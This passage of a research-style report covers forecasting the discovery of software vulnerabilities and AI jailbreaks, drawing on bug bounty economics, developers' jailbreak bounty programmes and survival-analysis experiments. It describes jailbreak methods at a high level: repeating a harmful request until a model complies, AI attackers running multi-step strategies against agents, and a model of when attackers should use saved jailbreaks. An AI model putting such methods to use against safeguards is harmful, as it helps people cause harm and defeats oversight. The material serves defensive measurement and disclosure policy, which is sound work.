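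Linked finds make a forecast less certain even when its average is right. If four independent finds are expected next month, the chance of none is about 2%. If finds instead arrive in batches of four, with one batch expected next month, the chance of none is 37%, and there is a 26% chance of eight or more. A response team sized for the average would be idle in some months and overwhelmed in others.

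### An independent test on web browsers

Most researchers who proposed a model also tested it, usually by fitting it once to the whole vulnerability record. In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci took a stricter approach, using vulnerabilities from 30 major releases of four browsers: 12 of Chrome, eight of Firefox, five of Internet Explorer and five of Safari. They counted each release's vulnerabilities separately because a new Firefox version could differ from the last in 30% or more of its code.

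The researchers fitted eight models to each release's record as it stood at month six, month seven and so on, for a total of 4,063 partial records. A fit scored 1 (good) if its P-value was at least 0.80, 0 (bad) if it was below 0.05 and 0.5 (inconclusive) in between. A model passed if its average score was above 0.5, which meant it had more good fits than bad ones.

To test forecasting, they kept each curve unchanged and scored it against the record up to 24 months later. One of the models is a straight line through the cumulative count, which means a constant discovery rate, unlike Rescorla's linear model, in which the rate rises or falls over time.

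Nguyen and Massacci left Anderson's model and Rescorla's linear model out of the forecasting test because both fitted very poorly. For releases between six and 12 months old, the straight line forecast best. Several models were adequate three months ahead, but only the straight line was adequate six months ahead. At 12 months ahead, the straight line scored about the pass mark and the other models scored below it.

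The S-shaped models' forecasts improved as releases aged. From a release's second year, the logistic model forecast best, and by month 24 all three S-shaped models gave adequate forecasts a year ahead. No model gave good enough forecasts 24 months ahead, whatever the age of the release.

The scoring favored the models, because a curve fitted at month 12 and scored at month 15 was tested on all 15 monthly totals, including the 12 used to fit it. The models' failures are therefore more convincing than their passes. The partial records also overlap heavily, since they come from only 30 releases, so the differences between models are less certain than they would be with thousands of independent records.

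A straight line probably forecasts best early on because young releases have so little data. A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, and a few months of discoveries are not enough to estimate its ceiling. The extra parameters end up fitting random variation that a straight line would leave out. The stock of flaws can still be finite, with depletion too slow to detect in the first year.

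The results support forecasting soon after a launch by extending the current rate for a few months, but not estimating how many flaws remain or when people will stop finding them. Nguyen and Massacci also needed at least six monthly totals to fit any curve, and they judged weekly counts too erratic to use. Most of the newer browser releases lasted less than a year, so the straight line was the right choice for nearly their whole lives. An AI developer that replaces its main model every few months might likewise retire a model before it had enough data for any other curve.

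These studies also measure time from release. None fitted a curve to the vulnerabilities the maker found before launch to predict what outsiders would find. They are evidence about forecasting from the first months of public use, but they don't show whether pre-launch test results can predict the discovery rate on the first day.

### The honeymoon after a release

Vulnerability discovery follows a different pattern straight after release. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, measured the time from a version's release to its first disclosed vulnerability and followed disclosures up to the fourth. They had up to a decade of data for several versions of some products. They called the delay before the first vulnerability the honeymoon, and explained that attackers need time to learn how a new product works but are already familiar with code carried over from an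 earlier version.

Several models do not predict a honeymoon, in which the wait for the first vulnerability is longer than the wait between the first and the second. If the discovery rate is constant, the two waits should be equal on average. In the exponential and logarithmic models, the rate is highest at release, so the first wait should be the shortest. The logistic model can produce a honeymoon because its discovery rate starts low.

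Ignoring a honeymoon leads to forecasts that are too low. Suppose researchers find no vulnerabilities in a product for three months and then find two a month. After six months they have found six, and a line drawn from the release date gives a rate of one a month. That line forecasts six more in the next six months, but the actual number is 12. Nguyen and Massacci's straight line could avoid this error because it did not have to start from zero on release day. A developer that sees no jailbreaks in the first few weeks has the same problem, since it can't yet tell whether its model is hard to jailbreak or just unfamiliar to attackers.

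### 2026 as a stress test

All these forecasts assume that people's ability to find flaws changes slowly, but in 2026 it changed quickly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla began looking for flaws in Firefox with AI systems that could discard false alarms by writing and running their own tests. Mozilla had tried older AI models, but they produced too many false alarms to be practical.

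Monthly figures that Simon Willison copied from Mozilla's chart allow a simple test of a straight-line forecast. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in every month of 2025, 258 in total. Extending that rate predicts 86 fixes for the first four months of 2026. Mozilla made 585, with 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April figure alone was higher than the total for the previous 15 months. A line refitted at the end of March, after the increases in February and March, would still have fallen far short of April's figure.

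Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, and outsiders reported 41. Some of the bugs Mozilla has described had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years, and at least one was in code that people had already fuzzed extensively.

A curve fitted to Firefox's CVE entries would have shown almost none of the jump. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that most countries and companies use to identify vulnerabilities by number. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself, so 316 of them in one Firefox release became three CVE entries.

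The CVE catalogue can also grow for reasons that have little to do with discovery. FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecasts the number of CVEs each year, and DRJ (2026) reported that its forecast for 2025 was off by 7.48%. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reported that FIRST had forecast 13,873 CVEs for the first four months of 2026, but the actual number was 20,293, or 46% more. Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, attributed the gap almost entirely to two organisations that had greatly expanded their cataloguing. One of them, GitHub, went from 785 entries to 4,313 as it gave CVE numbers to old advisories that had never had them. Vulnerabilities credited to AI were under 1% of the total at that point.

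Gamblin refitted the forecast with the new data and predicted 65,632 CVEs for the year, but that forecast also failed. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 between January and October, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Gamblin's refitted model had predicted about 33,600 for May to October, and roughly 69,500 appeared. The range FIRST published in February did better because it was so wide. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reported a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, which still contained the count at the end of October.

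By summer, cataloguing alone could no longer explain the growth. Epoch AI (2026) counted only serious vulnerabilities published by 21 well-known organisations, to exclude less reliable submissions. The monthly record was about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, but the count reached about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly caused some of the increase, but greater interest in looking for bugs may have added to it.

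Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tried to isolate the effect of Mythos Preview on vulnerability disclosures. Anthropic had given a group of large US firms early access to it through Project Glasswing, while Chinese and Russian firms could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others. The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms disclose under different rules. Still, it is the best evidence that a greater ability to find vulnerabilities, and not just cataloguing, had raised the counts.

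The number of vulnerabilities that attackers used hardly changed. Mosk found no rise in exploited vulnerabilities among the firms with access, and the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that published vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while known exploited ones rose by 10%. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. For now, a forecast of how many vulnerabilities people will find is a poor predictor of how much harm will follow, though the exploitation figures may rise because evidence of exploitation often appears months after publication.

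### What a jump in finding ability does to the curve

A sudden improvement in tools may let testers find the same flaws faster, or find flaws that nobody could have found before. These two changes affect the discovery curve differently, as the exponential model shows. In the previous section's example, a product has 60 flaws and testers find 5% of the remaining ones each month. After two years they have found about 42, and the curve predicts five more in the next six months.

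If a new tool makes the search ten times as fast, the rate jumps from about one find a month to nine, and testers find 17 flaws in the next six months. After that almost none are left, so the old forecast of monthly finds goes from too low to too high, even though the ceiling of 60 flaws was correct throughout.

Now suppose that the tool is no faster but brings another 163 flaws within reach. The rate again jumps to nine a month, but testers find 47 flaws in six months and many more remain, because the old ceiling was an estimate of only what the old methods could find. In the first month after the jump, the two cases produce about seven and nine finds, and random variation would hide that difference. A forecaster would need several more months to tell the two cases apart.

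Measuring effort instead of calendar time solves only part of this problem. If a new tool finds the same flaws ten times faster, the forecaster can count each month as ten and keep using the old curve. That adjustment doesn't work for flaws the old methods would never have found. The 2026 evidence suggests that much of the change came from such flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe bugs at least a decade old in widely used code had become several times more frequent. Mozilla said it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

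Refitting the curve after the jump is also risky. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted an exponential curve to CVE counts and warned that it would predict poorly, because every logistic curve looks exponential at first. Limited repair capacity can distort the record in the opposite direction. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations whose repair teams can handle only so many flaws at once, while new code keeps adding more. Mozilla needed over 100 people to write and review its fixes. If a team like that reaches its limit, the monthly count of fixes levels off, and a curve fitted to that count would imply that the flaws were running out.

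The safest response is probably to discard the old trend and start again from the month of the jump. An old product then has only a few months of usable data, like a newly released browser, and the best forecast is a straight line for the next few months. Ozment warned in 2007 that a new type of vulnerability or a new detection tool could quickly make any estimate obsolete. Estimates of jailbreak resistance have the same weakness, because a developer testing a model before launch can measure it only against the search tools that exist at the time.

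## Bug bounties as evidence on effort, price and what gets reported

Better search tools changed how fast people found software flaws in 2026, and money can change it too. Unlike a vulnerability database, bug bounty records can include what each find cost, how many people contributed and whether they came back. Researchers have studied software bounties for more than a decade, and AI developers now run similar programmes for jailbreaks.

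### What software companies got for their money

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, found that over three years in the early 2010s Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties on Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties on Firefox. Mozilla paid a fixed amount per flaw and averaged $3,000, while Google usually paid little but occasionally a lot, and averaged about $1,160. The browsers differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that Google's variable rewards worked better.

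Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. According to Network Computing, Chrome's programme cost an average of $485 a day and Firefox's $658, and the researchers estimated that one developer on a browser security team costs about $500 a day. Each company therefore got about a quarter of its patched flaws for roughly the cost of one developer. The typical recipient had earned only one reward, so the supply of reports depended on newcomers.

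Other companies hire a platform to run their bounties. In *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015) studied two such platforms, Wooyun in China and HackerOne in the United States, and found large and growing communities of hackers on both. Organisations that paid more tended to receive more reports, but a considerable number of organisations received fewer over time.

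Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most had a burst of finds in the first weeks and then a slow decline. Across all 35, weekly finds fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the number of weeks since launch, so a typical programme was getting about 40% of its first week's finds by week 10 and about 20% after a year. There were exceptions, such as Twitter, whose finds arrived at a nearly constant rate, and VKontakte, a Russian social network, whose finds peaked months after launch.

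Flaws may have been running out, but Maillart and colleagues found that hunters also had a financial reason to leave a programme. For one researcher in one programme, the chance of making a k-th find fell as k^(−1.85), while the total reward rose as k^1.40. The expected payoff, their product, therefore fell as k^(−0.45), so at the tenth find it was about 35% of its value at the first. Across many programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19. Each researcher also eventually ran out of finds in any one programme, though Maillart and colleagues put the upper limit at about 40 in one place and 400 in another.

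New researchers were therefore valuable. The number of finds in a programme grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers enrolled, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to the different skills and ways of thinking each person brings. Some of the relationship probably runs the other way, because programmes with many easy-to-find flaws attract more researchers.

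New programmes also drew people away from old ones. In a regression on 1,212 monthly observations, each programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. An AI developer's count of reported jailbreaks could therefore flatten because a rival had opened a bounty, even if as many jailbreaks were left to find as before.

The best test of price comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive domains from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers in the 18 months before the change and the six months from July. They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in the average reward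 paid. The elasticity for all vulnerabilities was 0.2, so doubling the average reward would increase finds by about 20%.

The elasticity for the top tier was 7.2. Google went from receiving one top-tier find every three months to more than three a month, while the average payment rose from about $7,400 to $16,600. These figures are based on only about six top-tier finds before the change and 20 after it, and the 95% interval for the elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32. A separate bounty for cloud products, which Google launched in October 2024, may also have contributed to the increase. Still, a forecast made in June 2024 from the old rate would have been two top-tier finds by December, and Google received 20, although its products had not become ten times less secure.

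The higher rewards attracted a small group of very productive newcomers, but the total number of newcomers was not noticeably higher than usual. Some existing researchers turned to the higher-paying flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues suspect that researchers were already finding most of the easy flaws they could.

### Price as a measure of security

If people look harder when the reward rises, the reward needed to get a flaw reported might measure how secure a product is. Stuart Schechter, Andy Ozment and Rainer Böhme (not the Böhme who studied fuzzing) worked on versions of this idea in the 2000s. Suppose a company offers $10,000 for any new flaw. Finding one presumably costs more than that if nobody claims the money, and less if claims arrive steadily. The lowest reward that reliably brings in new flaws is then an estimate of what an attacker would have to spend.

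Ozment proposed an auction to find that price. The reward starts at R₀ and rises at a steady rate ε:

R(t) = R₀ + εt

Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so anyone who holds out for a higher reward risks losing it all.

Suppose a developer offers $5,000 for a universal jailbreak and adds $1,000 a week. Three teams could find one, at costs of $8,000, $20,000 and $60,000. The first team can cover its costs from week 3, but it would rather wait for a larger reward. In week 15 the reward reaches $20,000 and the second team has a reason to start, so the first team has to claim the reward before then. The developer learns that a jailbreak costs between $8,000 and $20,000.

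The developer then fixes the jailbreak and lets the reward keep rising. If the fix also defeats the first team's other ideas, the next claim should come when the reward is between $20,000 and $60,000, which would be evidence that the model is harder to break. If the first team can find another jailbreak for $8,000, the next claim will come almost at once, which shows that the fix achieved little.

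An unclaimed reward is a censored observation. It sets a lower limit on the cost of finding a flaw, but only if the people who could find one want the developer's money, and often they don't.

Competition among finders is one reason a bounty's price can overstate a model's security. A team that needs $10,000 of work to find a jailbreak, and thinks there is an even chance that someone else will report first, won't start until the reward reaches $20,000. An attacker doesn't need to be first and still spends only $10,000, so the price makes the model look twice as secure as it is.

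Black-market buyers can make the error larger. If a criminal pays $100,000 for a jailbreak that costs $10,000 to find, a finder willing to deal with criminals will ignore the developer's offer of $50,000. The developer sees the unclaimed reward and concludes that a jailbreak costs at least $50,000 to find, which is five times the real figure. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which reports on joint work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone does not control the market for unpatched flaws. HackerOne sells bounty services, but this conclusion does little to promote them.

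Bounty prices don't reflect the effort of unpaid finders, who may post a jailbreak for free on launch day. A reward can also understate effort when hunters work partly for reputation. For example, a hunter may do $30,000 worth of work for a $10,000 prize and the credit.

If people repeatedly claim a reward, that is fairly good evidence that the flaw costs no more than the reward to find. An unclaimed reward is much weaker evidence that the flaw costs more, and it gets weaker as the black market grows.

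Even a real price rise is hard to interpret. *Google Boosts Bug Bounties as Fewer Chrome Flaws Found* (Lemos, 2012) reported that Google raised its minimum Chrome reward from $500 to $1,500 after reports declined. The theory predicts such a rise if a browser is getting more secure, but Google would also have to raise rewards if hunters were leaving for other programmes, as they did on HackerOne.

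### How Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI announce a maximum reward and decide who may try for it, rather than running auctions. In August 2024, Anthropic opened a programme for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet deployed. It accepted only flaws that were repeatable and could draw out many kinds of harmful output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The next round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It closed on May 18, and four days later the participants moved to a new programme on Claude Opus 4.

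OpenAI began its bio bug bounties with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). It ran further rounds on GPT-5 (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025) and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026 it turned these rounds into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6.

| Start | Target | Top reward | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's undeployed safeguards | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
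| May 2025 | Anthropic's new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | $25,000 | Invited and approved researchers |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | $25,000, then $50,000 from July | Approved applicants |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 | Approved applicants |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 | None | Anyone |

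The definition of success changed between rounds. For GPT-5, a participant had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that got answers to all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first person to do this, so at most one participant could win the top prize, however many succeeded. It also promised $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts. For GPT-5.5 there were five questions, all on biology, and only the version in OpenAI's Codex desktop app counted. Comparing wins on the two models would therefore mix the strength of the safeguards with the difficulty of the challenge.

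We can't infer a change in the price of universal jailbreaks from the doubling of the reward in July 2026 either, because OpenAI did not explain the increase in its announcement or say whether anyone had won the earlier reward. The increase would suggest that universal jailbreaks had become expensive if no one had claimed the earlier $25,000, but if several people had, it might only show that OpenAI wanted more of them.

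Skilled people also have other ways to earn money. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that from November 2026 OpenAI would pay more than three times as much for an exceptional security flaw as for a universal jailbreak. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in October Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Based on the HackerOne evidence, contests like this should draw some people away from the developers' own programmes.

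Participants in the paid programmes sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers every prompt, model answer, finding and communication. Anthropic's forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both found jailbreaks professionally, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

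The unpaid Fable 5 programme has much looser rules. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models it affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made the programme this open because it was under pressure after the US government restricted the model. The programme shows that a developer can run an open channel for at least one kind of jailbreak.

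### Companies with no channel for jailbreaks

Most AI companies offer much less. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists as sellers of AI products. Of these, 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability of any kind, 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

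Among the companies that mentioned AI, eleven had policies that referred to jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. By contrast, ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted it, and nine of ten accepted model extraction, in which an attacker copies the model. The jailbreak figure comes from very few policies, but the pattern is the same at the largest developers. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded the same exclusion at Google and no bounty at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

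The companies give fairly similar reasons. Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. Meta objected to problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI to ones it can't fix directly. Google's first reason makes sense in ordinary security, where the victim is usually another user whose data the attacker steals, but much less sense for a jailbreak that helps someone plan an attack, because the victims are outside the chat.

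The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have published advice for developers who do want such reports, based partly on UK AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest. Professional Security reported that they distinguish between bounty programmes, which pay for ways round safeguards, and disclosure programmes, which receive them without paying. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the main principles are that a developer should define the scope clearly, fix known weaknesses before opening the programme, and make each report easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving it a unique identifier.

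Two of these principles would help with counting. Identifiers make it possible to separate new jailbreaks from repeats, which is necessary for drawing a discovery curve. Fixing known weaknesses first removes the easiest finds before the curve starts, so early reports will come in more slowly than they would for an untested model. The two agencies also warn that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

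### What the rules do to a count

If outsiders find 20 distinct jailbreaks of a model every month and the developer hears about 10% of them, the developer's discovery curve rises by two a month. As long as the share stays at 10%, the curve has the right shape and can forecast next month's reports, but any estimate of the total will be ten times too low. If the developer opens a public channel and the share rises to 30%, reports jump to six a month even though the model hasn't changed.

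Such changes are common. Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to AI-related rules at 46 companies between 2018 and 2025, and more than half concerned which flaws were eligible. A forecaster would therefore have to record every rule change alongside the dates of the finds, and probably start a new curve after each major change.

Developers probably hear about only a small share of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give several reasons. People who are turned away from a bounty or refuse to sign an NDA may have no safe way to report a dangerous biology jailbreak. Looking for one can break the developer's terms of use, which creates legal risk. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Users of Google's products can mark an answer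 as unsafe, but the form has nowhere to describe the method that produced it.

People who sign an NDA may find many jailbreaks, but the public will learn of them only if the developer chooses to publish them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If that many exist, a programme that pays only the first winner will record a tiny fraction of them.

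Developers also grade the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic score biology submissions against criteria that participants can't see, and that a developer has a reason to grade low because a confirmed universal jailbreak is bad publicity. Counts can be unstable even when the scale is published. Anthropic's proposed scale for cyber jailbreaks has five levels, from informational to critical, and adds up scores for how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

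The fourth score gives a technique the highest score if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The same jailbreak can therefore rate as more severe if its finder posts it online, and a count of severe jailbreaks would rise as more people published, even if the safeguards stayed equally strong.

The first score depends on the date. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Scoring this way is sensible for judging danger, but a forecaster should fit a curve to ungraded counts, or at least keep the grade each jailbreak received when it was reported.

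Counting bounty reports can overstate the number of real flaws. Most reports to Google's bounty lead to no confirmed flaw, according to Wang, Banchio and colleagues, and a raw count of jailbreak submissions would presumably be as noisy. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) also argues that counts of reported flaws ignore how likely an attacker was to find each one. A hundred obscure jailbreaks that no attacker would have found may matter less than one that criminals were about to use.

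### Saving the best jailbreaks for later

Attackers might also keep a jailbreak secret by not using it yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a skilled attacker may do better to wait for a more capable model. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to notice and block, and the same jailbreak would be more profitable on a stronger model.

The essay expresses this trade-off in a small model. The chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months, and the profit from using it grows by one unit every τ months, the time that AI capabilities take to double. The expected value of waiting Δ months is:

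U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and the essay uses the doubling time of that length, about 4.3 months, as τ. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months should then wait about 13 months before using it. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working and would be worth about four times as much if it does, so its expected value is 1.9 times its value today. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

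Nobody knows the half-life of a jailbreak, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. The essay cites an estimate of about five years for secret software exploits, but developers retrain their safeguards far more often than software makers rewrite old code. Each new model may also come with new safeguards that block a saved technique. The author also concedes that some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, so attackers have little reason to save techniques that will be easy to replace.

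Impatience further weakens the argument for waiting. If the attacker also values money half as much for every six months of delay, the combined half-life for a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life falls to four months, and the best wait shrinks from 13 months to about six weeks. The model also assumes the attacker can use the jailbreak only once. Someone who could use it for months without the developer noticing would have no reason to wait.

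The argument therefore fits a few patient, well-funded groups much better than the people who produce most of the public record, who want a bounty or an audience now. Saved jailbreaks would be missing from one model's curve and could appear soon after the launch of a stronger one. The essay adds that some capable attackers have not started looking yet, because today's models aren't useful enough to them. A forecast based on the previous model would miss both the groups saving jailbreaks and the attackers who haven't started. However, a burst of jailbreaks at launch wouldn't prove that anyone had been saving them, since a popular new model attracts more people anyway.

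### A shared clearinghouse, and the case for secrecy

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a plan by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would collect reports of flaws, pass each one to every affected company and set a period of secrecy while the companies respond. Researchers acting in good faith would get legal protection. They would fill in a standard form that identifies the system, the time, the flaw and how to reproduce it. For flaws in a model's output, they would also state how often the bad answers occur.

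Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that also grades jailbreaks by one public standard and pays rewards from a fund that developers contribute to. It would publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Their precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process, although developers don't have to respond.

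Published counts and dates would give forecasters most of what they need for a discovery curve. Neither proposal includes the hours people spent looking, but a clearinghouse could ask for a rough figure on its form.

Developers have valid reasons for secrecy. A jailbreak that leaks before it is fixed can help someone cause serious harm, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. Anthropic says it limited its 2025 bounty to invited researchers so that it could answer submissions promptly, which fits the UK agencies' warning about workload. Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Jailbreaks also often transfer between models, so details of one that a developer has patched may still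 help someone attack another developer's model.

That last point supports keeping the technique secret for longer than is usual with software, and sharing it with other developers. The NDAs don't clearly allow such sharing, although members of the Frontier Model Forum have a separate agreement to share information. Developers may also keep jailbreaks secret for fear of lawsuits, since a record of known jailbreaks could help someone prove negligence. The safety arguments don't apply to publishing a monthly total of confirmed jailbreaks, along with the number of people who looked and the hours they spent, because an attacker could do almost nothing with those numbers.

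## Experiments that measure how much effort a jailbreak takes

Bounty records rarely include the hours people spent looking. Laboratory experiments can measure effort directly because the researcher sets the number of attempts and records which ones work. Experiments on jailbreak effort measure three different quantities that are easy to confuse.

The invented red team from earlier illustrates all three. It found narrow jailbreaks after 10, 25, 60, 130 and 290 hours. If the technique it found at hour 10 works on 30% of attempts, then 30% is the success rate per attempt with a known technique. The effort to the first new technique is 10 hours. The four finds over the next 280 hours show the rate at which further distinct techniques appear.

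These quantities can change separately. If the developer blocks the technique from hour 10, its success rate drops from 30% to zero, but the team may find the next one as quickly as before. Testers might need 10 hours to jailbreak each of two models, even if one has a single weak point and the other has hundreds. A vulnerability discovery model describes only the rate at which people find new, distinct techniques, and almost no published experiment measures that rate.

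### Survival analysis of repeated attempts

Survival analysis is a statistical method for studying the time until an event happens. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment, even when some are still alive at the end of the trial. In a jailbreak experiment, a forbidden request that has not yet succeeded corresponds to a patient who is still alive.

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applied this method to a very simple attack, repeating the same request. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. Topol took 60 harmful requests from a public benchmark and sent each request up to ten times to each of three small models, stopping at the first jailbreak. Another AI model judged the answers.

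The survival function S(t) is the probability that a request has still not succeeded after t tries. The hazard h(t) is the probability that it succeeds on try t if all the earlier tries failed:

h(t) = [S(t − 1) − S(t)] / S(t − 1)

The Kaplan-Meier estimator calculates S(t) from data that include censored observations. If nᵢ requests are still under test at try i and dᵢ of them succeed on that try, then:

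S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplying over all tries up to t

Suppose a tester plans five tries for each of five requests. One request succeeds on try 1, one on try 2 and one on try 4. Another fails all five tries, and the tester has to abandon the fifth after two failed tries. Counting the abandoned request as a failure gives a success rate of 60%, and dropping it gives 75%. The Kaplan-Meier estimator counts it only for the two tries it received. One of five requests succeeds on try 1, one of the remaining four on try 2, and one of the two still under test on try 4. The estimated probability that a request resists all five tries is therefore 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.3, which gives an estimated success rate of 70%.

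In Topol's experiment, 93% of the requests had not succeeded after ten tries against Qwen 3 (4B), compared with 90% for Llama 3.2 (3B) and 48% for Phi-3 Mini. The gap between Phi-3 Mini and the other two is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Llama and Qwen could easily be. The judge is another source of error, since it disagreed with human labels on 17% of a separate set of test cases.

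The hazard for Phi-3 Mini fell with repeated tries. About 43% of requests succeeded within five tries, but only 16% of the remainder succeeded in the next five. Topol suggests that a model is more vulnerable early in an attack and that developers could monitor it more closely then. A simpler explanation is that the easy requests succeed first and leave the hard ones. Phi-3 Mini complied with 16 of the 20 misinformation requests but only 5 of the 20 about illegal activities. If each try starts a fresh conversation, the model itself doesn't change between tries.

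Topol's summary also shows how censoring can mislead. It gives Llama 3.2 a median time to jailbreak of two tries, although 90% of requests had not succeeded after ten tries. A survival curve that never falls to 50% has no median, so the figure must describe only the six requests that succeeded. The summary also gives Phi-3 Mini a median of two tries, but 57% of requests had not succeeded after five, so the real median is between six and ten.

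### Counting strategies instead of tries

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, tested a more capable attacker against AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. The benchmark has 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each, making 176 prompts. For each task, one AI system wrote attack strategies, each a complete multi-step plan, and another tried to carry them out in conversation with the target. The attacker had up to ten strategies per prompt and up to ten messages per strategy, and it stopped at the first success.

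Here the unit of effort is the strategy. If S_H is the number of the first strategy that works for harmful request H, the discovery function is:

Dis(s) = Pr(S_H ≤ s)

This is the share of requests for which at least one of the first s strategies worked. It equals one minus the survival function. Talokar and colleagues summarise the whole curve in one number, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD), by adding up its values as far as the budget S_max:

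RMJD(S_max) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max)

For example, suppose an experiment tries up to five strategies on each of five requests. Against model A, four requests first succeed at strategies 1, 2, 2 and 4, and one never succeeds. Against model B, four first succeed at strategies 3, 4, 5 and 5, and one never succeeds.

| | Dis(1) | Dis(2) | Dis(3) | Dis(4) | Dis(5) | RMJD(5) |
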